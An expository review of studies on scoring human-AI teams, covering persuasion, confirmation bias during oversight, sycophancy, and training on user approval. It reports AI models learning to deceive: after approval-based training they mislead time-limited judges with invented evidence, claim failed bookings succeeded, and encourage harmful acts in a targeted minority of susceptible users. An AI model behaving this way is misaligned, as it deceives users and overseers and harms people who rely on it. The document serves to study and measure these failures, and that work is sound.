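Stronger persuasion does not always produce more acceptance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe et al., 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

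Participants followed the AI's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Reliance declined when the explanation was meant to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

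GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so with two options, team accuracy would stay the same if users' acceptance of wrong predictions rose 2.3 times as much as their acceptance of right ones. If both rose by 5 percentage points, team accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the explanations were harmless.

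In some settings, people hardly distinguish good advice from bad. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants followed good and poor treatment advice about equally often. When the AI wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Models that try to persuade

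*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a language model could move people towards right and wrong answers. The 888 participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for right answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question.

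| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

In an experiment, Claude helped people more than human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and harmed them more when arguing for the wrong one. If people responded the same way to an assistant that always argued for the answer it believed and was right 90% of the time, they would score 79.7% with Claude's style of persuasion, 76.4% with the human style and 70.2% without help. A developer optimizing the team score would choose Claude's style, even though it makes people worse at resisting the assistant's errors. Claude's style gives a higher score than the human style whenever the assistant is right more than about 62% of the time.

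Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and in the statistical analysis this partly accounted for its advantage. Liu and colleagues urge caution about this result because they counted words without considering context, and such words may occur alongside other persuasive features.

People also learned to resist Claude's arguments. The share who accepted its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question. After confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, people followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and users of an assistant that is right 90% of the time would have far fewer opportunities to learn.

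*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined 91,000 conversations and more than 466,000 checkable claims. Models persuaded people most when they packed their messages with information, but training that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from historical London trials. Another model played the juror, and the reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose. When the juror began with a 10% belief in guilt, training increased one model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. The number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six.

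Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the model could earn a reward without lying. It sometimes failed to recognize that claims it had invented were false, and this happened more often as training went on. The best remedy combined instructions about acceptable methods, honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. Making the model better at detecting invented claims did not reliably make its arguments more honest.

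The prosecutor's training was harsher than training on a team score because the prosecutor earned its reward whether or not the defendant was guilty. A team score gives no credit for persuading a user of a wrong answer. But it doesn't measure whether the reasons given are sound, so an invented citation that persuades a user to accept a right answer raises the score as much as a real one would.

### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

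In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving people time to check an AI's answers protects them against persuasion. The study was part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and finally spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

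After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right on roughly 74% of the questions, no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Half received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its work, but these did not significantly change their accuracy.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller for wrong answers. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

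Experts checking work in their own field might do much better, and so might anyone checking answers that are easier to verify. But the experiment shows that a user can persuade herself of a wrong answer while honestly trying to test it. An evaluator who saw 20 minutes of research in a transcript would probably count it as careful checking.

In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed similar questions with a language model. The model alone scored 75%, people who talked with it scored 69%, and those who also read arguments for both answers scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

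Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a model beat both the model and unaided people. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions might also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. If the suggestion is correct, the team's advantage came from what people already knew rather than from evaluating the model's answers, and it would shrink as models learned the same facts.

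### Informing and persuading

One objection is that persuading people of true things helps them. In the worked example, the persuaded user makes 10 mistakes per 100 tasks instead of 12.4, and she may be glad of it. People often reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right answers only 34% of the time and rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time.

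People and the AI disagreed on 34 of every 100 decisions. The AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13. People's final decisions were right in about 17.5 of the 34. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right in 21, but they would have caught none of the AI's 13 errors instead of about 10.

Even without persuasion, a team's score can rise while more AI errors get through, so an increase in accepted errors does not prove manipulation. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently, and that a second person decides when they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The drawback is that 22% to 49% of cases need a second person, depending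 on the dataset.

The objection is sound if only the number of right answers on tasks like those in the test matters. But persuading a user to accept everything only brings the team to the AI's own score, and automation would do the same without using her time. Milder persuasion could in principle do better. If it raised both acceptance rates in the worked example by 0.3, the user would accept every right answer and still reject 30% of the wrong ones, for a team score of 0.915. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues gives little reason to expect this, because acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

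A reasonable test of whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them is whether it leads them to accept more wrong answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow an AI from how well they distinguish the cases in which they should. The team score cannot be used for this test, because an explanation that passes and one that fails can receive the same score. In the worked example, T is 0.894 both for an explanation that raises r1 to 0.80 and leaves r0 at 0.40 and for one that raises r1 to 0.85 and r0 to 0.58.

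This test may seem too strict for honest information about an AI's overall accuracy. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with AI advisers of varying quality. When they didn't know the advisers' accuracy, they tended to lose by relying on the weaker ones. When they did know it, they relied on the advisers less and avoided the losses. Accurately telling people that an AI is excellent would probably make them accept more of its answers, including wrong ones, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. An evaluator could tell all participants the AI's accuracy, then test whether its explanations make them accept still more wrong answers.

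Some explanations might help users judge an answer rather than just persuade them to accept it. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. They did this by selecting the ratings in which wording and confidence already matched. In those ratings, readers' trust followed the model's accuracy more closely, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

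The test requires more tasks as the AI improves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in r0 from 0.4 to 0.5, an evaluator needs about 385 decisions on wrong answers in each group, or more if each participant makes several of them. Without planted errors, that takes about 3,850 tasks per group when the AI is right 90% of the time and about 19,000 when it is right 98% of the time.

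## When the human teammate also grades the result

When the user grades the result herself, every wrong answer she believes counts as a success, so a developer can raise the score by persuading her to accept wrong answers. The developer gains nothing by doing this if an evaluator checks every final answer against the truth.

Scoring is circular when the human teammate also grades the result, because the AI has just influenced the person judging it. The AI affects both the work and her beliefs about the work, so a change in either can raise the score.

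### How approval can rise without better work

Suppose a share q of all results are right, and the user approves a share a1 of the right results and a share a0 of the wrong ones. Her approval rate is then

approval = q × a1 + (1 − q) × a0

Now suppose 70 of every 100 results are right, and the developer makes the assistant present its work more convincingly without making the work any better:

| | Right results approved | Wrong results approved | Approval | True quality |
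|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 61 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 70% | 70% |
| After | 67 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 85% | 70% |

Before the change, the percentage of results the user approves matches the percentage that are right only because her mistakes cancel out. She rejects 9 right results and approves 9 wrong ones. An evaluator who compared the two percentages at that point might conclude that her approval was a reliable measure of quality.

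At her original approval rates, each extra point of true quality raises approval by a1 − a0, or about 0.57 points. To gain 15 points of approval through quality alone, the developer would have to raise true quality from 70% to 96%. After the change, an extra point of quality raises approval by only 0.36 points, so making the user easier to persuade also reduces what the developer gains by improving the work.

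Letting the user grade the result can also make it look as if she contributed when she didn't. Suppose the assistant alone scores 70% against an answer key and the user changes nothing. If the evaluator bases the team score on her approval and gets 85%, T − A is 15 points, even though the team's answers are the same as the assistant's.

### An experiment with time-limited judges

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at getting approval.

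The study used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to a problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The models were small for the time, with about 7 billion parameters.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests. This was a simple way to approximate how people check code, since human judges in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

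People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
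|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed all four tests that a judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

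Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training program cut each story to a few hundred tokens, and in about 87% of cases the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could respond only to how plausible an argument sounded. In the programming task, the program also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

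Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three versions and did not recruit human judges. The original researchers replied that people often lack the time or information to check a model's work fully, and that the design reflected this.

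The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default. But the judges did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and a reward model that has no access to the source is a reasonable stand-in for a user who doesn't have time to read it. The two studies suggest that training on approval teaches persuasion mainly when the judge cannot tell whether the work is right, because otherwise being right is an easier way to win approval. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for feedback from users, rather than hired raters, has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, and a team score given by users would be feedback of this kind.

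A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a much larger share than before training. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were literally true but misleading.

### How people misjudge their own assisted work

Users can misjudge their work even if nobody has trained the AI to win their approval. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, found an example among programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developers could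 use AI on each task.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. At these rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developer would think it had taken 80.

The times the developers reported for each task contradicted their own overall impression. They knew roughly how long each task had taken, but to judge the effect of AI they also had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. A user who grades a team's result has the same difficulty when asked how much the AI helped. The trial measured speed rather than quality, so it is most relevant to team scores that take time into account.

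The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a new experiment with later tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. These figures may understate the benefit, since some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks for the same reason. METR believes AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

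Developers may therefore be right that AI now makes them faster but wrong about how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, who reported a median speed gain of 3x. They reported a median gain in the value of their work of between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR knew of no study other than the 2025 trial that had compared developers' beliefs with measurements of the same people.

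AI-assisted work also creates some problems for people other than the user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' output kept growing, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. If a developer grades her own session as soon as it ends, her grade won't reflect a bug that a colleague finds the following week.

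Companies often infer users' preferences from their behaviour, for example from how often programmers accept an AI's suggestions. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such measures track performance. They gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could, with no AI or with one of seven models. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

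In the study, models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive. But how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat reliably matched only how helpful they thought the AI was, not how well they performed. The models are old and most participants were students, so the exact relationship may have changed. The study still gives a reason to distrust acceptance rates, which are tempting to use because a product can easily record them.

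### Grading against known answers

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to compare the result with a known answer. Wen and colleagues tried this as a training signal, rewarding the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main experiment.

This works only if the answer key is complete. The two simplest tests in the main programming experiment were also a kind of answer key, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. Keys can also contain mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they examined the apparent errors of a strong fact-checking model.

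An answer key that covers only the final answer gives the developer no reason to help the user understand that answer. After the reading model was trained on known answers, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure. An AI that is better at the task than the user can also raise an objective score by persuading her to accept everything it suggests. And much of the work people do with AI, such as designing a campaign or writing a report, has no answer key.

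### Outside raters

When work has no answer key, an evaluator can ask people who took no part in it to grade it. Ju and Aral (2025) did this in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. They randomly assigned 2,234 participants to work with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both kinds of partner could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had until afterwards.

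The teams produced 11,024 ads. About 1,200 other people then rated mock-ups of the finished ads, 40 each, on seven-point scales for the text, the image and how likely they were to click. These raters had not talked to the AI or spent 40 minutes working on the ads, so they could not be swayed by the conversation or by a wish to justify their own effort.

Human-AI teams scored 0.33 points higher on text and 0.13 points lower on images. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on ads from either kind of team. Human-AI teams also submitted 50% more ads per person. Participants judging their own work might have noticed the extra output and the better text, but they would have been less likely to notice that their images were slightly worse than those of teams they never saw.

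The independent ratings make the team score more trustworthy, but they do not separate the person's contribution from the AI's. No person or AI worked alone in the experiment, so the results measure neither uplift nor the marginal human contribution. Ratings of individual ads also miss problems with the whole collection. Ju and Aral compared the wording of the ads and found that those from human-AI teams were more alike, which could matter to a client who wants a varied campaign.

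Outside raters can also be persuaded by the text that persuaded the user. The judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were outsiders who did not know which model they were judging and earned more for being right. Hiding the source of a text prevents favouritism towards a person or a product, but it does not make an invented statistic less convincing. An evaluator can remove the AI's explanation and show raters only the finished work. This helps when the work is a diagnosis or a number, but if it is a report, the raters still have to judge its arguments.

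Giving raters more time, the original sources and relevant expertise should help, but it makes each rating more expensive. Replacing human raters with an AI judge is cheaper but may bring the circularity back. When Ju and Aral had an AI rate the ads, it rated the two kinds of team equally on images and rated ads from human-AI teams as more likely to be clicked. Human raters had found neither result. Ju and Aral consider this unsurprising because GPT-4o had helped make the human-AI teams' ads.

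### Waiting for the outcome

An evaluator can also measure how the work performs once people use it. Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in click rate, cost per click or how long people spent reading the report.

The field test supported some of the raters' judgments. Ads with better-rated text had a higher click rate, and ads with better-rated images had a lower cost per click. But the raters' statements about whether they would click did not predict clicks once the analysis controlled for text and image ratings. People can apparently judge whether an ad is clear or attractive better than they can predict whether they would click on it.

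Real outcomes are noisy, however. A one-point higher text rating was associated with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher, and the average rate was about 0.15%, so the better text from human-AI teams should have raised their clicks by only about 1.5%. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 46 million views for each kind of team, almost 20 times as many as the test had. X's software also helped decide who saw each ad, so the results partly depend on its choices.

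Delayed judgment can be much more informative when the outcome is clear. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant on feedback from a language model playing the customer. One version learned from feedback given immediately after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after the simulated customer found out how the purchase turned out.

The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant for product information. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and decided whether to keep it. Finally, all participants rated the assistant again.

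| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

An evaluator who saw only the immediate ratings would have judged the two assistants about equally good. People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well they had actually done when they used the other assistant, but not when they used the one trained on immediate feedback. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the rating was less informative about the assistant that the researchers had trained to maximize it.

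Waiting does not expose every failure. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. Outside an experiment, users may not connect a bad outcome with advice they took months earlier, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcomes to avoid the wait. If the simulator does not take the conversation as input, the assistant cannot improve the simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably. But the simulator would still have to cover the consequences that matter.

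An outcome can also be a poor proxy for the goal. A misleading headline might attract many clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the report. Ju and Aral partly guarded against this by measuring how long people read, but a developer could also find ways to raise reading time.

### When the user is the right judge

For some work, the user seems to be the only proper judge. If she wants help with a wedding speech or a plan for her weekend, strangers would rate the result by their own tastes and could penalize what makes it right for her.

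This objection is right about what she wants, but her rating also depends on her beliefs about facts. She can decide that she needs an 8K television and still be wrong about whether a particular model has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues still ask the user to judge, but only after she knows what she has bought. The same approach would suit the speech, which she could rate after giving it, and the plan, which she could rate after the weekend.

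The human teammate's authority to grade the result is also weaker when other people bear the consequences. One developer hesitated to rejoin METR's experiment, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Someone working on a private project may reasonably prefer AI even if it slows her down. But an employer who wants to know whether AI saves time needs a measurement, and a colleague who has to maintain the code has a claim to judge its quality.

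The hardest case is an AI that changes what the user wants. Suppose a user disliked a certain style of writing but came to prefer it after months with an assistant that writes that way. Having her grade the result later does not help, because the assistant has influenced her later judgment too. An evaluator could ask her to write down her aims before the session and judge the result against them, but this would penalize an assistant that had shown her something better than she had imagined. When this judgment differs from her later one, the evaluator could report both and ask her why she changed her mind, though her explanation might still repeat what the assistant told her.

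## Systems tuned for user satisfaction

Satisfaction is how a user feels about working with an AI, which is different from her judgment of whether the result is right. She may enjoy a session that produced a bad report, or resent an assistant that kept finding real mistakes in her work. Users usually report their feelings accurately, though they often approve wrong answers when they grade their own results. But their feelings depend on much besides the quality of the work, so a developer can raise satisfaction without improving the work.

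### How satisfaction becomes a target

Designers of team tests have good reasons to ask users how they feel. Kulveit and colleagues include the person's experience and sense of control among their human-centred outcomes, since a high team score is worth little if people hate the work or feel that the machine is in charge. Researchers usually measure both with a questionnaire after the session. Companies can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, choices between two answers, or records of how often people come back.

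Satisfaction becomes a target when a developer uses signals of user satisfaction to train a model or choose between versions. RLHF trains on these signals through a reward model, also called a preference model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that most of the data used to train preference models records short-term preferences, which may differ from what is good for users in the long run.

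Sycophancy can arise from this process without anyone intending it. If people rate agreement and praise a little higher than correction, the preference model learns to score them higher too, and training then produces more agreement and praise.

A test with an answer key penalizes sycophancy, because agreeing with a user's mistake loses the team a point. Adding user satisfaction to the metric can reward sycophancy instead. Suppose a user proposes a wrong answer on 10% of tasks and a right answer on the rest. A candid assistant objects to each wrong answer and persuades her half the time, so the team scores 0.95. A sycophantic assistant always agrees, so the team scores 0.90. If she gives five stars when the assistant agrees and two when it objects, the candid assistant's average rating is 0.94 of the maximum and the sycophantic assistant's is 1.00.

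If satisfaction has weight w in the metric and the team score has weight 1 − w, the sycophantic assistant scores higher whenever w is above about 0.45. If the candid assistant can persuade the user only a fifth of the time, that threshold falls to 0.25. Candour improves the score less with a stubborn user, because each objection annoys her just as much but she corrects fewer mistakes.

### Whether people like the teammates they score well with

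The conflict would matter little if people mostly liked the AI systems that helped them succeed. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and may give each other only a few kinds of hint. A team scores between 0 and 25.

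Each of the 241 participants played four games with one AI and four with another, from a pool of eight AIs. They earned a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of games, they rated the AI on six statements, such as "I understand the bot's intentions" and "I trust the bot to do the right thing". The researchers added these up into a teamwork rating with a maximum of 35.

The correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was 0.35. One of the eight AIs chose its moves at random, and without it the correlation fell to 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. A team that scored 10 points more rated its AI only about 2 points higher. No other measure the researchers tried strongly predicted the ratings either.

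People seemed to react strongly to moves that looked foolish. Participants could press a button whenever they found the AI's last move questionable. Of the presses that followed a card play, 43% came after the AI played a card already known to be unplayable. The other 57% followed plays without this obvious error, though some may have been bad for other reasons.

A developer can please people and raise the team's score by removing real blunders, but some good moves look like blunders. Siu and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that observers first took for a mistake and later recognized as decisive. They suggest that developers who want people to like an AI teammate should train it to avoid such moves or explain them in advance. Training it to avoid them would make people rate the AI more highly but lower the team's score.

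Hanabi players can barely communicate, so the AI has no room to flatter its teammates. The weak correlation therefore shows that how much people like an AI can be a poor guide to how well the team performs, even without sycophancy. An AI that can talk has many more ways to make itself liked.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when a user makes a false claim and the AI agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader kind, which it calls social sycophancy, in which an AI affirms the user's actions or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her but still tells her what she probably hoped to hear.

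One study compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

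Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair the relationship |
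|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones. Neither a warmer style nor a label saying the advice came from an AI significantly changed these judgments, although people thought less of advice with that label.

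Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those in the live chats said they were 13% more likely to return to the AI with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". A developer who compared the two versions by rating or expected repeat use would have chosen the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to apologize.

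The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support, so the results do not separate the effect of being affirmed from the effect of being criticized. In the live chats, participants gave the AI only their own side of the dispute, and some of those who became more convinced they were right may have been correct. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them, but participants had less at stake in them. All the experiments measured what people intended to do after a single exchange.

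### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update, which reached all users on April 25, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

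OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This resembles the earlier example, in which the sycophantic assistant wins once satisfaction has enough weight.

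OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account does not include a comparison that removes only the thumbs signal. It is therefore uncertain how much of the change came from user ratings. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

User approval also affected the decision to release the model. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

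The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of evidence. If training on ratings had made the model better at winning approval at the expense of honesty, more ratings would only have confirmed that users approved. The testers noticed a problem because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written standards and their own taste. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

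### Training that singles out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour so broadly that OpenAI noticed within days. An earlier experiment suggests that training on user ratings could also produce problems that affect few people and are harder to find. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users.

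In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

In another setting, simulated users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior, it learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It could identify the susceptible users from background information that hinted they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers found that the result did not depend on this particular hint.

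An evaluator could easily miss behaviour like this. If it affects 2% of users, it can change the share of thumbs-up ratings by at most 2 percentage points. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of finding no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the training.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's results on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead.

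Because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions so that harmful behaviour would earn approval, their experiment cannot show how many real people would respond this way. They argue that a small minority would be enough for a model to learn the behaviour, which is plausible given that their models learned to identify such users even when they were one in fifty. The models they tested are now old, but a more capable model would presumably be better at recognizing who is susceptible.

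### How users rate disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team of four including two Anthropic researchers, looked for related problems in real conversations with Claude. They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, value judgments less their own, or actions less consistent with their values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone really values, they mostly measured the potential for these effects.

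A language model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and flagged 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In most cases where beliefs were at risk, the AI had endorsed something the user already thought, and it seldom invented facts. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three effects appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The problem would therefore rarely appear in team tests built around programming.

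The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

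The ratings in the last group are low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. The contrast still makes sense, because a user who realizes she made a mistake can mark the AI down for it, while one who still believes something false has no reason to.

Some of the flagged users asked Claude for complete messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. They contributed about as much as someone who approves an AI's work without reading it, and some later felt the lack of their own input. A typical complaint was "It wasn't me." A rating taken when the message was ready would have missed this later regret.

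These findings do not prove that users prefer to be disempowered. People may be especially grateful for help with personal problems. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer. The researchers' definition of moderate potential also includes a pattern of asking "what should I do", which many people would call ordinary advice-seeking. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

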